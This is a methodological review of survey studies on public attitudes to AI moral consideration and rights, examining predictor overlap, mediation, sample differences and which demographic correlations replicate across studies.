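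The individual coefficients are harder to interpret because the three beliefs are correlated. Techno-animism correlated at .59 with mind perception and at .75 with anthropomorphism, and mind perception and anthropomorphism correlated at .68. When predictors are this closely related, their separate coefficients depend on fairly small differences between them. Techno-animism's coefficient of .26 for advocacy, compared with .21 for anthropomorphism, is therefore not good evidence that techno-animism matters more. The three scales may be measuring much the same thing, a readiness to see something like a mind in a machine.

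Anthropomorphism predicted every forecast in *World-Making* but neither future mind perception nor moral exclusion in Pauketat and Anthis. The most likely reason is that the scales differ. Pauketat and Anthis used eight items about nonhumans in general, including how far a cheetah experiences emotions. The four AIMS items used in *World-Making* covered only robots, computers, AI and digital simulations. Someone who readily attributes emotions to cheetahs may attribute none to computers, so a general tendency to see human qualities in nonhumans seems to matter less than seeing them in machines.

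### Do the predictors restate the outcome?

People who agree that "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans" tend to reject the statement that considerations of fairness apply to artificial beings. This is unsurprising, because anyone who agrees with the first statement has already expressed a view about the moral standing of AI.

Substratism is supposed to mean valuing a being less because it is made of non-biological material, but that item does not mention material. Someone could agree with it because they think AI cannot feel, or because they put humans above all other beings. The other substratism item in AIMS, "Humans have the right to use artificial beings however they want to", does not mention material either, so both items measure low moral consideration whatever the reason for it.

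Anthropomorphism overlaps with mind perception in a similar way. On the anthropomorphism scale, respondents rate how far the average robot has consciousness, and on the mind perception scale, they rate how far current AI has feelings. In Pauketat and Anthis, anthropomorphism predicted only perceptions of mind in current AI and the value placed on current AI's feelings. The overlap between the questions could explain this result, since the "average robot" is presumably one that exists now.

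Positive emotions overlap with moral consideration too, because two of the five are respect and compassion. Respondents also rated their substratism and emotions shortly before answering the questions about fairness and rights, so a wish to be consistent may have strengthened the associations.

The researchers have classified some of these measures in more than one way. Pauketat and colleagues treated mind perception as a form of moral consideration in the 2021 AIMS report but as a predictor in *World-Making*. Anthis and colleagues, who include the same researchers, grouped the substratism items with moral concern and the anthropomorphism items with mind perception.

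Pauketat and Anthis address the related worry that respondents may have projected their feelings about AI onto their judgements of its capacities. They reply that the survey asked about AI as a group, so attachment to a particular robot is unlikely to have influenced the answers, and that the questions about emotions did not mention any capacities. This is a reasonable reply about projection, but it does not address the similarity between the substratism and fairness questions.

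A better defence is that, in their data, substratism also predicted future mind perception (β = −.30). The questions about whether future AI will think or feel have no moral content, so similar wording can't easily explain that association. The substratism and fairness items are also logically compatible. Most people think dogs count for less than humans, yet many of them would say there are fair and unfair ways to treat a dog.

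A more cautious comparison uses only the first four blocks, which exclude substratism and emotions. These blocks explained 45% of the variance in moral exclusion, or 40% after adjustment. Techno-animism accounts for about nine percentage points of this, roughly as much as the whole demographic block, which explained 8% after adjustment. The techno-animism items mention spirits and boundaries but not fairness or rights, so the association with moral exclusion is harder to dismiss as overlap between the two measures. Beliefs still predict moral exclusion well in this comparison, but their advantage over demographics is much smaller than the gap between 13% and 70%.

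Researchers could avoid the problem by measuring substratism indirectly. They could describe two beings with the same thoughts and feelings, one with a biological brain and one with a silicon brain, and ask how wrong it would be to harm each. The difference between a person's two answers would measure how much it matters to them what a brain is made of. Someone who showed little concern for either being would no longer count as prejudiced against silicon.

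### When a belief hides a personal characteristic

A small coefficient for a personal characteristic can mean that it doesn't matter, or that it matters by way of a belief. Researchers call the second possibility mediation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trait correlates at .30 with moral concern for AI and at .50 with the belief that machines can feel, and that this belief correlates at .60 with concern. In a regression with both predictors, the trait's coefficient is

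(.30 − .50 × .60) / (1 − .50²) = 0.

The coefficient for the belief is

(.60 − .50 × .30) / (1 − .50²) = .60.

The trait's zero coefficient means only that the trait does not predict concern among people who hold the belief equally strongly. The trait may still affect concern by making people more likely to hold the belief. If so, its total effect is .50 × .60 = .30, and changing the trait would also change concern.

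The same numbers would arise if the belief came first and led people both to have the trait and to care more about AI. The trait would then have no effect on concern, despite the correlation of .30. Regression can't distinguish these possibilities. Believing in machine minds may make someone a science fiction fan, but it can't affect their age, so we can rule out this explanation for age.

*World-Making* reports a result close to this example. Exposure to AI, which combines interaction with media exposure, correlated at .33 with the forecast that AI welfare will be an important issue, but its coefficient in the full regression was only .10. Based on the correlations, adjusting for mind perception, techno-animism and anthropomorphism alone would reduce the association to about .09, so these three beliefs can account for almost the entire fall. People with more exposure to AI tend to see more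 mind in it, and people who see more mind in it tend to expect its welfare to be an important issue. The data do not show whether exposure causes people to see more mind in AI.

Adjusting for beliefs can even reverse the apparent direction of an association. Older respondents in *World-Making* were more likely than younger ones to forecast that advocacy for AI rights would be necessary (β = .09). Pauketat and colleagues suggest that a longer experience of society may lead older people to expect oppression to continue. However, the coefficient compares older and younger people with the same beliefs about machine minds. If age correlated at −.14 with each of the three beliefs, the path through them would contribute

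−.14 × (.18 + .26 + .21) ≈ −.09,

and the overall association between age and the forecast would be zero.

An age coefficient that does not adjust for beliefs about AI minds is more useful for testing whether older people are less supportive, while one that does adjust is more useful for testing whether their support differs for reasons other than those beliefs.

Mediation also requires that beliefs about AI minds affect moral concern, as the experiments in *Mental Models of Autonomy* suggest they do. But moral concern can also affect those beliefs. Pauketat and colleagues cite two studies in which people perceived more mind in artificial beings that someone had harmed. If seeing a robot as a victim makes people more likely to attribute a mind to it, part of the correlation between mind perception and moral concern exists because concern affects belief.

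### What AI is and what it does

Substratism, techno-animism and mind perception all concern what AI is. People might also support rights for AI because of what it does for society. For example, someone with no view about whether AI feels could still think that an AI that cures diseases has earned some protection.

*Earning Their Rights!* (Schenk and Müller, 2025) examines two grounds for granting AI moral rights, its ontological properties (what kind of thing it is) and its social impact. The study uses a convenience sample and a large random sample from Switzerland. The random sample is valuable because most other evidence comes from Americans who chose to join survey panels.

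Support for AI rights is not moral consideration if the person would protect AI only while it benefits humans. Such support could also disappear if the benefits did, while support based on a belief that AI can suffer should last even if a particular AI turns out to be useless.

The American studies measured expected harm rather than expected benefit, and expected harm was a weak predictor. In Pauketat and Anthis, realistic threat had no significant association with moral exclusion, although it predicted less support for policies that protect AI. In *World-Making*, people who found AI more threatening thought advocacy slightly less necessary but expected slightly more cruelty (β = .05).

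A straight-line coefficient may miss part of the relationship between perceived threat and support for AI moral consideration. Pauketat and Anthis tested for a curve, theorizing that people deny AI moral standing when AI poses no threat, grant it when the threat is moderate, and become prejudiced when the threat is high. They found a curve of some kind for threat to human identity, where moderate threat was associated with greater support for AI rights, but none for realistic threat. Their scale for identity threat was unreliable, so this result needs repeating with better questions.

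Even a precise estimate for threat would not show whether support depends on what AI is or on how it benefits people, because people who expect no harm from AI may not expect any benefit either. An experiment could test this by randomly describing an AI as able or unable to suffer, and as useful or useless to society. If support depends on what AI is, respondents should give more protection to a useless AI that can suffer than to a useful one that can't.

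## Which correlations replicate

A correlation replicates when a new study tests the same predictor against a similar outcome in an independent sample and finds an association in the same direction and of comparable size. A link between age and willingness to let robots vote, for example, would not replicate a link between age and the belief that robots feel pain, because the outcomes differ.

Statistical significance is not one of the conditions. Two studies can both find a correlation of .12, and only the larger may call it significant. It is more useful to ask whether the two estimates differ by more than chance would allow. For correlations from separate samples of n₁ and n₂ people, the standard error of the difference is about

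√(1/(n₁ − 3) + 1/(n₂ − 3)).

Pauketat and Anthis had 283 respondents and Martínez and Winter had 1,061, so the standard error of the difference between their correlations is .067, and the correlations would have to differ by about .13 to be significantly different. Their correlations for political ideology, .17 and about .13, differ by only about .04.

There are often fewer independent samples than publications. The answers that Pauketat and colleagues collected for AIMS in 2021 appear in that year's report, in Anthis and colleagues' analysis of 3,500 responses and in *World-Making*. Agreement among these publications is therefore partly due to shared data. Later waves of AIMS avoid this overlap by recruiting new people and excluding earlier participants. But the same team asks the same questions, so any flaw in the wording recurs. That team also conducted Pauketat and Anthis's survey.

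### One title, two papers, one set of Americans

De Graaf and colleagues published two papers called *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?*, and their abstracts seem inconsistent. According to the 2021 abstract, attitudes to robot rights depend on age, experience and the capacities people think robots will ever have. The 2022 abstract mentions only capacities.

The second paper can't be an independent test of the first because it reuses the first paper's sample. That sample was 200 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk in April 2020. The second paper added 97 Europeans and 142 people from Asia in a second round, for a total of 439.

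Both papers asked how far people favoured twenty rights for robots, from receiving updates to voting. They used cluster analysis to sort respondents with similar answers into groups, then tested whether the groups differed in age, gender and experience of robots. The size of these differences can be expressed as Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1:

V = √(χ² / (n × (k − 1))),

where χ² is the published test statistic, n is the number of people, and k is the number of clusters or the number of categories, whichever is smaller. The table gives V for each characteristic. With no real association, V would still be about .12 in the first paper and .07 in the second.

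| Characteristic | 2021 paper (200 people) | 2022 paper (439 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Age | .26 (p < .001) | .11 (p = .029) |
| Knowledge of robots | .23 (p = .013) | .10 (p = .138) |
| Encounters with robots | .19 (p = .075) | .11 (p = .071) |
| Gender | .12 (p = .415) | .02 (p = .941) |

Age remained significant in the larger sample, and in both papers people aged 55 and older were over-represented in the least supportive cluster. The 2022 text lists age and continent as exceptions to its statement that demographic factors had few strong relations with views on rights. The papers therefore disagree less about age than their abstracts suggest. Knowledge of robots was no longer significant in the larger sample, and encounters with robots fell just short of significance in both papers.

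At least two things could explain the weaker age result in the second paper. First, the published averages imply that the added respondents had a mean age of about 32, compared with 40 for the Americans, so they included few older people. Second, Americans were over-represented in the most supportive cluster, and the tests did not adjust for continent. Combining older, more supportive Americans with younger, less supportive respondents from other countries hides part of any tendency for older people to be less supportive within each country.

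The first result may also be too strong. The 2021 paper describes its clusters as based on respondents' opinions "combined with their demographic characteristics". If age helped to form the clusters, they would differ in age by construction. The paper also misleadingly labels its least supportive cluster "people aged 55 and older". That cluster, which averaged 1.36 out of 7 for rights such as voting and owning property, consisted of 32 people with similar opinions. Older people were only more common in it than in the rest of the sample.

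Dreksler and colleagues provide a better test of the age finding. Four years after de Graaf and colleagues, they asked a different sample about "computing rights", using nearly the same examples (updates, energy and self-development). Older people were again less supportive. Unlike de Graaf and colleagues, however, Dreksler and colleagues specified that the AI had subjective experience.

### Prolific and the general public

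In late 2024, Pauketat and colleagues put the AIMS questions to two American samples at the same time, 1,099 people from Ipsos and 1,510 from Prolific. The Prolific sample was more liberal, averaging 2.83 on the five-point political scale, compared with 3.14 for the Ipsos sample. Far more of the Prolific sample had also had a conversation with a robot or AI (64%, compared with 29%). Within surveys, liberals and frequent AI users tend to be more supportive, so one would expect the Prolific sample to be more supportive too.

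Prolific users scored 0.45 standard deviations lower on moral concern for AI, 0.22 lower on mind perception, 0.16 lower on activism and 0.14 lower on the treatment of sentient AI. They also perceived less threat from AI, and fewer of them supported a ban on developing sentient AI (57% compared with 66%).

Demographic differences do not explain these gaps. Pauketat and colleagues used Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which estimates how much of a gap between two groups comes from differences in their measured characteristics. On the treatment of sentient AI, Ipsos respondents averaged 3.98 and Prolific users 3.79. Given their characteristics, Prolific users should have scored about 0.23 points higher than Ipsos respondents, but they scored 0.19 points lower, which leaves 0.42 points unexplained. For moral concern, the measured characteristics accounted for only 4% of the gap.

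Prolific users must therefore differ from other Americans in some way that the researchers did not include in the model. One candidate is scepticism about current AI, since 64% of Prolific users said no sentient AI exists yet, compared with 45% of the Ipsos sample. But whatever makes Prolific users less concerned could also cause this belief.

The decomposition also makes it possible to estimate correlations that Pauketat and colleagues do not state directly. Each characteristic's contribution to the gap is

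contribution = (Ipsos average − Prolific average) × slope,

where the slope is the change in the outcome for each one-point rise in the characteristic, averaged over the two samples. For politics and the treatment of sentient AI, the contribution was −26.8% of 0.19, or −0.051 points. Ipsos respondents were 0.31 points more conservative, so the slope is

−0.051 / 0.31 ≈ −0.16 points per step.

This corresponds to a standardised coefficient of about −.12. The coefficient for activism is about −.11, but those for moral concern and mind perception are close to zero (.03 and .04). Exposure to AI, which includes stories and news about it, has coefficients of .13 to .19 for all four outcomes. The coefficients for age are harder to estimate because the report gives only age bands. The bands suggest that Ipsos respondents were a year or two older on average, which would put the coefficients between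 −.1 and −.2. None of these estimates has a margin of error.

The sample difference does not invalidate correlations found on Prolific, since a lower average does not by itself change a correlation. The danger is that a correlation among Prolific users may differ from the correlation among the public as a whole. Suppose half the public resembled the Prolific sample and half resembled the Ipsos sample, and exposure to AI correlated at .15 with moral concern within each half. The Prolific-like half would have about 0.33 standard deviations more exposure and 0.45 less concern. Across the whole public, the correlation would be

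(.15 − .25 × .33 × .45) / √((1 + .25 × .33²)(1 + .25 × .45²)) ≈ .11.

A study on Prolific would then get the direction of the association right but overstate its size by more than a third. Adjusting for demographics would not help, because the measured characteristics don't account for the difference between the halves.

Pauketat and Anthis, Martínez and Winter, and Dreksler and colleagues all recruited their public samples through Prolific, so some people may have taken part in more than one of the three surveys. Researchers could check how much the platform matters by testing whether each characteristic's slope differs between the two samples in the 2024 data. The data from both samples are public.

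### The seven characteristics compared

A correlation counts as recurring if at least two independent samples show it in the same direction on broadly comparable outcomes and none clearly shows the opposite. Repeat waves of AIMS count as one sample. "Mixed" means some samples show an association and others do not. Sizes are absolute values of standardised coefficients or correlations. They exclude moral expansiveness because it mostly concerns beings other than AI.

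| Characteristic | Independent samples | Direction in each | Range of sizes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 4 | Older people less supportive in Pauketat and Anthis, de Graaf and colleagues' US sample, AIMS 2024 and Dreksler and colleagues' public sample (for autonomy and computing rights) | .1 to .2; V of .26 in de Graaf and colleagues | Recurs |
| Gender | 4 | No clear difference in Pauketat and Anthis or de Graaf and colleagues; none described for protecting AI in Dreksler and colleagues; differences on some opinions about AI in AIMS | .02 to .08 | Mixed |
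| Religiosity | 4 | No clear difference in Pauketat and Anthis; predicts some outcomes in AIMS; none described for protecting AI in Dreksler and colleagues' public sample; religious people slightly less supportive of equal treatment among their AI researchers | .02 to .03 | Mixed |
| Political ideology | 5 | Conservatives less supportive in Martínez and Winter, Pauketat and Anthis, AIMS and both of Dreksler and colleagues' samples | .06 to .17; near zero for mind perception | Recurs |
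| Attitudes to animals | 2 | Concern for animals goes with concern for AI in AIMS; no clear difference by diet in Pauketat and Anthis | About .15 for concern; .04 to .08 for diet | Untested outside AIMS for concern; mixed for diet |
| Science fiction exposure | 2 | Fans more supportive in Pauketat and Anthis and the AIMS supplement | .30 to .36 in Pauketat and Anthis | Recurs for fan identity, within one team; untested for amount read or watched |
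| Frequency of AI use | 4 | More contact goes with more support in Pauketat and Anthis, AIMS, Dreksler and colleagues' public sample and, for knowledge of robots, de Graaf and colleagues' US sample | .13 to .23 | Recurs |

The effect sizes cover only the samples whose published figures allow an estimate. Those for gender and religiosity come only from Pauketat and Anthis, so the narrow ranges do not show that several studies agree. The result for AI use combines different kinds of contact, including exposure to media about AI, and does not extend to owning a device.

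### Why the results disagree

Sample size explains many of the apparent conflicts. A study of 283 people has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about .17. The correlation detectable with the same probability is .16 for 320 people, roughly the number who answered each of Dreksler and colleagues' questions about rights, and .08 for the 1,232 people in AIMS 2021. Most of the correlations in the table are large enough to detect reliably in AIMS 2021 but not in the smaller studies.

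Suppose a characteristic really correlates at .10 with support. A study of 283 people would find a significant result only 39% of the time, and a study of 1,232 people 94% of the time. The chance that the small study finds nothing and the large one finds something is

.61 × .94 ≈ .57.

So two sound studies of the same real association would seem to disagree more often than not. Pauketat and Anthis calculated in advance that 206 people would be enough to test whether all their predictors together explained anything, assuming they explained about 11% of the variance. But a sample large enough for that test can easily miss the contribution of one characteristic.

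Significant estimates from small samples tend to be exaggerated, as with the few vegans in AIMS. With 283 people, a true correlation of .10 can be significant only if the study overestimates it. Estimates from the smaller studies in the table may therefore be too large, especially if the researchers highlighted them because they were significant.

Statistical power can't explain every disagreement, because surveys also ask about different things. In AIMS 2024, conservatism had an association of about −.12 with the treatment of sentient AI and almost none with moral concern, among the same 2,609 people. A team that asked only how much concern people should show for various kinds of AI might report that it had failed to replicate the political difference. Pauketat and Anthis also found a contrast between outcomes, with politics related to fairness towards AI but not to seeing minds in it.

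Differences in control variables can change the size of an association without any change in the underlying attitudes. Martínez and Winter did not control for age. If liberalism correlates at −.20 with age, and age at −.15 with support, their correlation of .13 would become

(.13 − .20 × .15) / (1 − .20²) ≈ .10

after adjustment. That is close to the adjusted estimates from AIMS, so the surveys may agree better than their published figures suggest.

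Researchers also use different standards for significance. Pauketat and Anthis applied a false discovery rate correction for multiple tests, while Dreksler and colleagues did not correct their exploratory regressions, so an association of the same strength could be significant in one paper but not in the other.

Dreksler and colleagues' results support the associations with politics and AI use better than the one with age. Their questions for the public covered 38 outcomes, from forecasts to regulation, and they tested five characteristics. If they ran every combination, about two results per characteristic would be significant by chance. They describe 15 significant results for AI use and 10 for political orientation, far more than chance would normally produce, but only five each for age and religiosity. Because answers to related questions tend to move together, a single chance pattern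 could account for several of the five in either case.

### Reviews and evidence from other countries

Studies of attitudes to AI would be difficult to combine in a meta-analysis because they differ so much. *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (2021), a literature review by Harris and Anthis, found five papers that surveyed whether people thought artificial entities might warrant moral consideration in the future. Agreement with favourable statements ranged from 9.4% to 70%. The respondents included students, online participants and members of the World Transhumanist Association, and the questions also varied widely, so Harris and Anthis found it hard to extract general trends.

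Correlations may be easier to pool than levels of agreement, because a question can make everyone more favourable without changing who is most favourable. For politics, weighting the estimates from Martínez and Winter (.13), Pauketat and Anthis (.17) and AIMS 2024 (.12) by sample size gives an average of about .13. This figure is rough because the three surveys used different outcomes and controls, and the AIMS estimate is for the treatment of sentient AI, one of the two outcomes that politics predicted. A proper meta-analysis would need each team to publish coefficients from models with the same small set of controls. It would also need the non-significant coefficients, since leaving them out would make the pooled estimate too high.

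Nearly all the public samples in the table are American, but the later survey by de Graaf and colleagues also included Europeans and Asians. Americans were the most willing to grant robots rights and Europeans the least. De Graaf and colleagues consider it premature to explain this difference by culture. They recruited people through different platforms in Europe and Asia, and excluded those who did poorly on an English test, which removed 72 of the 172 Europeans.

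A difference in average support between continents also doesn't show whether the same kinds of people are supportive on each. That would require separate correlations for each continent, but the 2022 paper tests age, gender and experience only in the combined sample. Separate tests would have had little power anyway. For an 80% chance of detection, a correlation would have to be about .28 among the 97 Europeans and about .23 among the 142 Asians, and most of the American associations are much weaker. A random national sample, like the Swiss one in *Earning Their Rights!*, would be better suited if it had at least 800 people, enough to detect a correlation of .10.
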